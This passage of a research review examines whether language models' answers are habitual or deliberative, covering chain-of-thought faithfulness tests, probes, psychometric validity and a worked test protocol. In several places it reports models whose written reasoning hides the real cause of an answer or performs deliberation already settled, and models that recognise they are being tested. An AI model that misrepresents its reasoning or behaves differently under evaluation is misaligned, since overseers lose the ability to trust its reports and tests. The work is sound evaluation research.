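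Habitual firmness can still be useful, like always buckling a seatbelt. It is less reliable when a harmful request uses unfamiliar language or a harmless one sounds alarming. Most moral tests contain few such cases because the test writers have already selected the relevant facts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that models generally did better than untrained people on standard moral vignettes. But they argue that these vignettes overstate the models' ability by leaving out the irrelevant information found in real decisions.

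## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model can write a page of reasoning that looks deliberative when it settled on its answer at the start. Researchers had reason to suspect this by 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but the models gave other reasons for them and never mentioned the examples.

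In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the written reasoning produces the answer by treating the chain of thought as another input to change. If the answer comes from the reasoning, removing part of it should often change the answer. They called this test early answering, though later studies mostly call it forced answering.

### Cutting the reasoning short

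Forced answering has five steps:

1. Let the model respond normally, and keep its chain of thought and final answer.
2. Cut the chain of thought at some point, such as the end of the first sentence.
3. Give the model the question and the part that remains, and make it answer at once.
4. Repeat this with longer and longer parts, up to the whole chain of thought.
5. Find the earliest point from which every forced answer matches the final one. This is the point of commitment.

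Suppose two models both give "5 cents" as their final answer to the bat-and-ball problem. The invented figures below show the probability each model gives to "5 cents" when forced to answer, with the rest going to "10 cents".

| Share of its reasoning the model sees | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

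Model A favours 5 cents before it writes any reasoning and keeps favouring it throughout. Model B favours 10 cents at first, 5 cents a quarter of the way through its reasoning, and 10 cents again by the halfway point. It settles on its final answer between 50% and 75% of the way through, and cutting the reasoning off at more points would narrow this range. The two responses might read equally well, even though only Model B's answer changes during the reasoning.

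*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) used the same five points on multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of the errors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B made after reasoning, it had settled on the wrong option by the halfway point.

A model made to answer partway through its reasoning must write something, so its answer isn't always one it has settled on. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, cut off maths responses from two models at several points and asked for the answer in two wordings at each point. In the first tenth of a response, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. Many of the early answers were evidently placeholders.

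A model can repeat a provisional answer before it commits to a final one. Mo and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B give an answer every 64 tokens and noted the first time it gave the same answer three times in a row without any sign of hesitation. That answer was right only 50.5% of the time, while the final answers in the same responses were right 90.7% of the time. Researchers therefore need the whole response to identify reliably when the model committed to an answer.

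### Easy questions and hard ones

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often, perhaps because the larger model could already answer more of the questions without reasoning.

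The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% partway through the reasoning, the model continued from the mistake and chose 4.67%, so in that case its answer depended on the written reasoning.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, repeated the comparison between easy and hard questions with much stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The easier questions came from MMLU and mostly require recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers looked for the model's final answer in three ways as the response went on:

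- They forced an answer.
- They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity.
- They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which answer it pointed to, if any.

When the probe can identify the answer long before a reader can, the model has more or less settled on an answer while its text still presents the question as open. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measured it by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader improved over the course of a response. A difference near 0 means that they improved at about the same rate, as they should if the model is working out the answer as it writes.

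| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Early commitment was typical for both models on the easier questions. On the hard questions, it almost disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 but only halved for GPT-OSS-120B, so difficulty is not the only thing that affects it.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show the contrast. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the answer was above 90% from the start. When the model was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would be right in Python 2. The model then considered how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed, so high probe confidence doesn't prove that the model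 has committed to an answer.

Phrases such as "wait" are some evidence of real uncertainty. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning steps in MMLU responses where the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in its other MMLU responses. But these steps still occurred when the probe was confident, and they did not reliably coincide with changes in its prediction, so a single "wait" doesn't show that the model was undecided.

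Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced a model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases and wrote about 760 more tokens after its last change. The results differed widely between tasks, and these figures exclude changes that lasted only a few sentences.

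| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Maths with a numerical answer | 23.5% | 1,193 |

The model generally decided early when choosing tools but not when doing maths, where its answer changed about three quarters of the time. Yet the maths responses also continued longest after the last change. On three harder tests, including GPQA-Diamond, the models still wrote 32% to 67% of their reasoning after the answer had stopped changing. Reasoning can be necessary for reaching an answer and still continue long after the answer is settled.

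### The sentence that settles the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the exact sentence at which a model commits. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of competition maths (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA-Diamond. After each sentence i, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it, pᵢ. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

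rise at sentence i = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If p is 0.30 with no reasoning and 0.35, 0.90 and 0.92 after each of the first three sentences, the second sentence is the boundary because p rises most there, by 0.55. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so answers mostly emerged suddenly.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. *Settle* (2026) reports a similarly early point for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, where most responses settled on a correct answer before the end, typically about a fifth of the way through.

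Scalena and colleagues left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, as well as those where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Their results therefore cover only cases where reasoning helped, and can't show how often a model has its answer before it starts reasoning. Excluding many of the easiest questions may also explain why they found difficulty less important than Boppana and colleagues did.

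To check that the two sides of the boundary differ, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME 2025 by up to 5. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because changes after the boundary left the earlier, correct working in view, while changes before it left the model with only damaged reasoning. Damaging half of the numbers in the later text also changed 28% of the answers, which suggests that the later text had some influence.

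Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to detect the boundary while a model was still writing, and stopped the reasoning there. This shortened the reasoning by up to 55%, with what they describe as little loss of accuracy. The loss depended on how cautiously they stopped. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal cut the reasoning by 39% and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row cut it by 26% and kept 98%. On the logic puzzles, the model's accuracy fell from 97% to 86% even though the reasoning was only 6% shorter.

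Replacing a model's reasoning with another model's gives more direct evidence that the text matters. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, did this on addition problems with three versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of training. All three were more accurate when they read reasoning written by the last version than by the earlier two. They may have followed better reasoning or just copied a correct sum, but either way their answers depended on the text.

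### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

Forced answering at 0% shows which answer a model would give without reasoning. Just before the model writes its first word of reasoning, a probe can instead look for the answer it will eventually give. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this on five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had to judge whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, whether some behaviour was acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

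The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random response ending in "yes" above a random one ending in "no". A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Written reasoning also tended to help most on logic, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing.

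To test whether the models used what the probes had found, Cox and colleagues shifted the models' internal numbers in the direction each probe had learned. This often reversed the answer, while shifts of the same size in random directions did so less often. Sometimes the models then supported the new answer with false claims, in one case that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In a model with a reasoning mode, however, the shifts rarely reversed an answer.

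Misleading reasoning can change a model's answer even when the model could have answered without any reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

### The car wash question in a small model

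If a model leans towards walking to the car wash from the start, its reasoning may only justify that choice. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, examined this in Qwen3-8B, using a prompt that placed the car wash 100 metres away. Jo used five sets of instructions, each with reasoning mode on and off, and ran each of the ten combinations 21 times.

Of the 210 responses, 194 recommended walking, 10 recommended driving, which was correct, and 6 recommended neither. In the 20 randomly sampled runs of each combination, 85% to 100% recommended walking, with or without reasoning. The answer template that had helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not help here. When Jo combined it with only the short adviser instruction, every response recommended walking. Nine of the ten correct responses came with reasoning mode on, so reasoning seems to have helped occasionally.

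A limit on response length initially made reasoning seem to reduce the mistake in Jo's experiment. The first version of the experiment limited responses to 1,024 tokens. With reasoning mode on, the model then recommended walking in only 45% to 95% of runs, depending on the instructions. But 31 of the responses had reached the limit before giving an answer, and these did not count as wrong. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens and reran the reasoning-mode half, the apparent benefit disappeared.

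The high rate of wrong answers doesn't show when the model settled on them. Jo counted the first recommendation in each response as its commitment, wherever it appeared. Scores for whether the answer came before the reasoning were too unreliable to use. The evidence about timing comes from an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

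Jo gave the oracle the internal activity from just before the recommendation and asked, "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" The oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 runs that ended with walking, and for 5 of 6 that ended with driving. On unrelated material, such as recipes and arithmetic, it answered "walk" only 4 times out of 23, so "walk" was not its default guess. Jo suggests that the model leans towards walking by default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this late in the process. If so, the few correct responses are the best examples of deliberation in the experiment.

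Six runs are too few to establish this, and Jo calls the internal results preliminary. The oracle's answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. As a check, Jo gave it the activity for the recommendation itself. It identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer the model would give.

The oracle might also have picked up the topic of the response rather than the model's leaning. Jo showed that it was not just repeating nearby words, since it often answered "walk" when both "walk" and "drive" appeared close by. A stronger check would use a question that mentions both options but clearly calls for driving, such as whether to walk or drive to an office 100 kilometres away. If the oracle still answered "walk", its answers about the car wash would be weak evidence of the model's leaning.

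### An early answer may still rest on real computation

A model that has its answer ready before it starts reasoning might be reciting it, but some models can also work through several steps without writing them down, as the experiment with filler dots showed. This ability may be fairly new. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that dots in place of reasoning did not improve accuracy. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) that meaningless filler made many newer models more accurate on simple synthetic tasks.

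Committing to an answer early is therefore no more a sign of habit in a model than answering quickly is in a person. The early answer should be judged by whether it depends on the relevant facts, which paired prompts can also test. Researchers could ask a model about washing the car and about buying a gift card, and force an answer to each before it writes any reasoning. If it answers "drive" for the car and "walk" for the gift card, it has taken the constraint into account without writing about it. If the answers differ only after several sentences of reasoning, the written reasoning probably produced the difference.

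### Later reasoning may be checking

The reasoning a model writes after committing to an answer may serve to check that answer, even if it doesn't change it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) argues against this because the answer never changed during 1,704 reasoning steps after commitment, across 314 responses, and real checking should sometimes have led to a revision. But a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes there were to find.

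Studies that count corrections suggest that models rarely fix their own mistakes after they reach an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight models wrote after their first candidate answer. This text took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the test, and raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected just five failures when it checked its work after reaching an answer, and all five were formatting errors.

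Planting a mistake is a better test because there is certainly something to find. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) chose 90 points in a small DeepSeek model's reasoning where it already had the right answer to a maths problem. They inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right only 32.2% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the planted sentence (94.4%).

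Later reasoning can therefore protect an answer from mistakes, even if it usually leaves the answer unchanged. The model in this test had already found the right answer once, which probably made the planted mistake easier to reject than one of its own.

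## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in models?

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes reliability (consistent results) as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A test of whether a model's answers are habitual should agree with other tests of the same property, should predict something outside the tests, and should not mainly track something else, such as question difficulty.

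Existing tests do not clearly agree. The paired constraint questions in CORE-100 and the riddles altered to remove their tricks both test whether a model responds to the facts of a question or to its familiar form. Of the three models that took both tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both, with a selectivity of 0.83 and 86% of the altered riddles right, and GPT-5.4 did worse on both (0.61 and 43%). Claude Opus 4.6 was almost as selective as Gemini, at 0.82, but got only 35% of the altered riddles right. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, and the riddle study used no reasoning mode, but a researcher who had run only one of these tests on Claude would have expected a different result on the other. Tests on people have the same problem, since scores on the two-step task are weak evidence of how strong a habit is.

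A measure can also meet one requirement and fail another. A load score should not respond to difficulty, and Gupta and colleagues' score hardly did, but it often failed to detect kinds of load it had not been trained on.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately and saying what does not count as the ability, such as repeating a memorised answer in a test of reasoning.

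### What does not carry over from people

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, warn that people and models may give similar responses using different internal representations. The table lists the main human methods, their nearest equivalents for models, and where each comparison fails.

| Test in people | Nearest change for a model | What does not carry over |
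|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | Remove or replace an agent's goal | A model doesn't get full or sick. It reads about the change and may miss it. |
| Contingency degradation | Change which choice pays off and show the results | The model's weights usually stay fixed, so it learns only from the text of earlier rounds. |
| Two-step task | Describe the same choices in text | The training data may include the task and published results. |
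| Deadline | Forbid or shorten written reasoning | The model can work through some steps without writing them. |
| Second task | Add sums or clutter to the prompt | The model can look back at the prompt and doesn't tire. |
| Quick answer, then a considered one | Force an answer partway through the reasoning | The forced answer may be a placeholder. |
| Process dissociation | Compare prompts where cue and constraint agree with prompts where they conflict | Nobody has shown that the two influences are independent in a model. |
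| Repetition priming | Repeat a word in the same context | The earlier words and answers stay in view. |

Response time is a particularly poor guide to effort in a model. Psychologists often infer from a slow answer that a person found the question hard. A language model may take from half a second to five seconds to make a decision, but Roitman notes that this time depends on the hardware, the input's length and how many requests the system handles together. The number of tokens a model writes is a somewhat better measure, but models often keep writing long after their answer has stopped changing.

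The developers of Centaur, the model trained on data from psychology experiments, proposed an indirect substitute. People take longer to choose between evenly matched options, so the developers compared human response times with how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities. The fit explained 87% of the variation. But Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, point out that Centaur had learned to predict how often people make each choice. When it predicts an even split, people probably found the choice hard and took longer over it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how long anything takes Centaur.

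### A preference for one end of the scale

Questionnaires raise a problem that also affects yes-or-no tests. A person who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who agrees with both may just like agreeing. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait from this response bias with a simple model:

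answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the strength of the trait and b is the bias. The value of k is +1 for items where agreement indicates the trait and −1 for reversed items. If F is the average answer to ordinary items and R the average answer to reversed ones, then

estimated trait = m + ½(F − R)

estimated bias = ½(F + R) − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who averages 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones has an estimated trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A model that averages 4 on both has an estimated trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire without reversed items would give both a score of 4. Selectivity cancels out a general preference for "drive" in the same way.

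Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Across five traits, people's average answers to ordinary and reverse-worded items were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), while the models' were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of those between people. Five models gave the same number to every item.

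These percentages describe differences between models, so they can be large because the models have similar traits, as might be expected after similar training. They don't mean that 90% of any one model's answer is bias. Among the ten proprietary models, bias was about the same as the typical person's on two traits and about twice as large on two others.

Scoring mistakes can create an apparent bias. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an earlier audit found that gpt-5.4-mini leaned towards agreement by 1.29 human standard deviations. The human data file stored answers to reversed items already flipped, but the model's answers were unflipped. The audit also used F − R as its index of agreement, which grows when answers follow the content of the items. When both sets of answers were scored the same way and the index was based on F + R, the shift fell to 0.21.

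### Familiar items and recognisable tests

Published tests may appear in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. PsyPost's *Early AI models exhibit human-like errors but ChatGPT-4 outperforms humans* notes that models may have solved Hagendorff's reflection problems from memory, even though the researchers had written new versions. New versions prevent a model from reciting a memorized answer, but it could still follow a memorized method.

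Scrambling the evidence is a more direct check. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) asked Claude to explain, from experimental results, what the parts of a well-known circuit in a language model do. Because the explanation had already been published, the paper repeated the test with the results randomly shuffled. If a model still gives the published explanation, it cannot have derived that explanation from the shuffled results.

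A model may also recognise that it is being tested without having seen the item before. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. Claude Fable 5, for example, recognised the car wash problem as a trick question. A model that does this might look for a hidden constraint it would have missed in an ordinary conversation, or apply one that isn't there. Researchers can put the same decision inside a longer everyday request and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the original test overstated or understated how well the model handles that decision in ordinary use.

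Wording and option order can change a model's answers even when nothing suggests a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews work in which changing the order of options, the direction of the scale or the framing gave the same model nearly opposite personality profiles. It also describes three models whose answers were internally consistent but did not group into the five traits the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Swapping the order of options in half of the runs keeps a preference for the first option from being mistaken for a preference for "walk".

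Researchers can also mistake inability for habit. For example, a model may get the bat-and-ball problem wrong because it is weak at algebra. Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing any knowledge or skill a task requires, including the ability to format the answer correctly.

### Can the inside of a model settle the matter?

Researchers could use an outside criterion to check whether their tests identify habits correctly. The model's own explanation is the easiest criterion to obtain but one of the least reliable. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) added a sentence to each multiple-choice question, such as one saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The added sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the researchers asked four models to explain their answers, three gave the expert's view as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases,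 and the fourth in 6.4%.

The information a model reports can even be separate from the information it uses. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B had to report an object's colour and apply a rule that depended on the colour. Altering one part of the model's internal activity always changed the reported colour and never changed the conclusion drawn from the rule. Altering another part did the reverse. The separation was only partial in a second model, Falcon3, where the change that always flipped the reported colour also flipped the conclusion in 49% of cases.

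Researchers have therefore looked for recall and reasoning in a model's activity. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) averaged the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, over 200 mathematics problems and over 200 factual questions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a prompt's position along it separated the groups perfectly. But a program given only the set of words in each prompt separated them almost as well (0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the direction may reflect the vocabulary of mathematics problems. Nabi also notes that the labels describe kinds of question, and a model may reason its way to a fact or recall the answer to a mathematics problem.

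A direction found in one version of a model may not work in the next. Nabi compared the original model with a version trained further on mathematics. A new direction still separated the two groups perfectly, but its average similarity to the old one was only 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

Switching off parts of a model gives better evidence that the model uses them. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) identified parts of Qwen2.5-7B that were more active during recall and others that were more active during reasoning.

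| Parts switched off | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

Two separate mechanisms would produce this pattern, but the experiment had only 30 prompts of each kind, so a 15% drop is about four or five prompts. One example of a reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model could answer by copying "Europe". Fartale and colleagues say that early layers support recall and later ones support reasoning, yet two of the three layers they found to be consistently specialised for reasoning are among the first few. They mention three families of models in their abstract but describe only Qwen2.5-7B in their methods.

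Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a less clear division. They measured how much a model's prediction error rises when its weights change in different directions. Some directions matter for many kinds of text, while others matter mostly for particular passages and so have little average effect. When the researchers removed the low-impact directions from a 7-billion-parameter model, it recited much less memorised text. It also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it could still reason logically and answer questions from a text it was given.

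Arithmetic therefore seems to share some machinery with recall in that model, although most people would call working out a new sum reasoning. Merullo and colleagues place the tasks on a continuum from recitation to reasoning. Their result also suggests that a task's name is a poor criterion for where it falls on that continuum, since we can't tell how the model solved a problem just from knowing that it was a mathematics problem.

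The criterion closest to the question of habit tests whether a model has the deciding fact and whether it uses that fact. In their follow-up to the car wash experiments, Li and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the constraint applied. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then ran each prompt with the constraint stated, copied the model's internal activity at one point, and inserted it while the model processed the version with the constraint unstated.

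Inserting the activity into Qwen3-14B raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to the tempting one by 6.4, which multiplies its odds by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, the change was −0.07. When the constraint did not apply, the insertion moved Qwen3-14B away from the right answer by only 0.84. This suggests that the activity did not simply carry the answer "drive", which should have pushed the model towards "drive" in both cases. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) likewise tests separately whether a model encodes information and whether that information affects its answer.

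None of these methods is yet an independent standard. The probe in Li and colleagues' study was trained on prompts that differed in wording as well as in constraint, so it may have partly learned to detect the wording. The missing effect in GPT-OSS-20B might mean that the model doesn't use the constraint, or that it uses it elsewhere. For now, internal evidence is most useful when it agrees with a behavioural test that could have come out differently.

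### Do models have two kinds of thinking?

Many researchers describe models in terms of fast and slow thinking. *Augment* (2025), a report by the behavioural science company BIT, counts dozens of studies at the frontier of AI that use dual-process theories to guide improvements to models. *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) uses dual-process theory to explain the limits of reasoning models, in reply to the claim that their thinking is an illusion.

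Brady and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*. They conclude that models can "mimic" System 1, by showing human-like biases, and System 2, when prompts make them reason step by step. They leave open whether the biases come from human-like processes or are a by-product of training on human text. "Mimic" is a careful choice of word, because a model trained on many examples of a human mistake can reproduce it without whatever caused it in people. They also note that models have failings of their own, such as inventing facts.

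Da Pelo and colleagues object more strongly to inferring a human-like process from human-like choices. They call this the ascription fallacy. Centaur's developers trained it to predict human choices, so its success at doing so says little about how it makes them. To show that other systems can do the same, Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose models information about the rewards in the two-step task and had them predict 300 human decisions. They scored each model by the average of

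−log(probability given to the choice the person made),

where lower is better. The last column of the table converts each score back into a typical probability.

| Model | Score | Typical probability of the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with reward information | 0.54 | 58% |
| Psychological model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick without the current trial's reward | 0.67 | 51% |
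| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |

Llama 4 Maverick came close to Centaur without any special training, but only when the researchers gave it information about the reward on the current trial. Without that information, it did hardly better than chance, so it may have scored well mainly because the information revealed the answers. The researchers also estimated Llama's probabilities from repeated responses but took Centaur's directly from the model, so small differences between the two mean little.

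Da Pelo and colleagues' logical point doesn't depend on this experiment. In the two-step task, a model can produce the pattern of choices expected from a planner because it plans, because it has learned which choices people tend to make, or because it has read about the task. But they also set requirements that a test of deliberation doesn't need. They criticize Centaur because its weights do not change during the task and because its memory has no human-like limit of three or four items. These are good reasons to doubt that Centaur works like a person, but they don't show that its choices fail to depend on the facts, which is all that "deliberative" means here.

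*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) instead models people on language models. In this theory, the brain completes patterns much as a language model continues a text. A quick response is a short completion, and deliberation is a long one. In the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents" and the equation for the bat's price may both be likely continuations. A person may feel this competition as doubt and start a longer chain of steps that resolves it.

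The theory can explain the effects of cognitive load without a second system. Rehearsing digits keeps interrupting the chain, which disrupts long completions but not short ones. The theory can also explain why more thought sometimes makes people more biased, since each new step follows from what came before. Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone who works out that figures on gun control contradict their politics, then finds reasons to distrust the calculation.

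They call deliberation a learned habit of thought. This is consistent with the definitions used here, because a person can start checking sums out of habit and still get an answer that depends on the numbers. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did only the habitual checking, going back over the options when a probe could already decode its answer. This fits a learned routine better than checking triggered by doubt. The theory is hard to refute, because practice can turn almost any response, including a correct logical inference, into a short completion.

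Even building two pathways into a network doesn't establish what they do. *AI Mental Models* (2026) describes a network for logic problems with separate pathways for intuition and deliberation. The deliberation pathway improved the network's results, but the paper does not claim that the network deliberates in the sense of constructing a possibility, searching for alternatives and revising its first answer.

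Even if one process produces both kinds of response, "habitual" and "deliberative" describe different relations between an answer and the facts. Brady, Da Pelo and Leibo and their colleagues could all accept the result of a paired test while disagreeing about what happens inside the model.

### A worked protocol

Suppose we want to know whether a model recommends email because it is fast. A typical question would be: "The embassy needs my original birth certificate by Friday. Email takes a minute and a courier takes a day. Which should I use?" The cue is the speed of email, and the unstated constraint is that nobody can email an original document.

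1. **Write new scenarios.** Forty should do, such as sending a house key or a door code, a cake or its recipe, and a blood sample or the test results. None should come from a published test.
2. **Change the deciding fact.** "Original" becomes "scanned", so the right answer changes from courier to email.
3. **Make an irrelevant change of the same size.** "Embassy" becomes "consulate", which should change nothing.
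4. **Weaken the cue.** A neutral sentence of similar length replaces the one about speed.
5. **Change the room to reason.** The model answers with one word in half of the runs and uses reasoning mode in the other half. The length limit must be generous, and unfinished responses count separately.
6. **Check competence.** A separate question asks whether someone can receive an original paper document by email.
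7. **Ask people.** Five judges choose the better option for each version, and scenarios on which fewer than four agree are dropped. A different group then answers the remaining questions, to give a fair human comparison.
8. **Fix the predictions.** The researchers publish their thresholds before they run the model.

Each scenario has 2⁵ = 32 prompts, one for each combination of the two facts, two nouns, two sentences, two amounts of reasoning and two orders of the options. Running each prompt ten times gives 320 responses per scenario and 12,800 in all. A program should read the chosen option directly, because a model used as a grader can make the same error as the model it grades.

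Adding scenarios reduces the error in average selectivity more than repeating the same prompts does. If selectivity varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error over 40 scenarios is 0.3 / √40, or about 0.05. Running each prompt a thousand times would hardly reduce it, because most of the variation is between scenarios.

The researchers might decide in advance to call the responses deliberative if selectivity is at least 0.8 and neither the irrelevant change nor the cue moves the answer by more than 0.1. They might call them habitual if selectivity is at most 0.2, the sentence about speed moves answers about originals towards email by at least 0.2, the irrelevant change moves them by no more than 0.1, and the model passes the competence check at least 90% of the time. Any other pattern would support neither label. Because the exact numbers are a matter of judgement,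 the researchers have to choose them before seeing the results. Here are five invented results from runs without reasoning.

| Model | Courier for original | Courier for scan | Selectivity | Effect of irrelevant change | Effect of speed | Competence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Habitual |
| B | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | Deliberative |
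| C | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | Neither |
| D | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Neither |
| E | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.00 | Neither |

Model A has the information that an original can't go by email but recommends email anyway, especially when the question mentions speed. Model C recommends a courier for everything, so mentions of speed don't explain its answers. It may have a different habit, perhaps one prompted by words such as "embassy", which another set of questions could test. Model D may lack the information needed for its errors to count as a habit. Model E responds to the deciding fact, but almost as much to an irrelevant change.

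If model A's selectivity rises to 0.90 in the runs with reasoning and its other results meet the thresholds, its responses are habitual when it answers at once and deliberative when it reasons first. If reasoning only makes it recommend a courier more often for both originals and scans, its selectivity will stay low.

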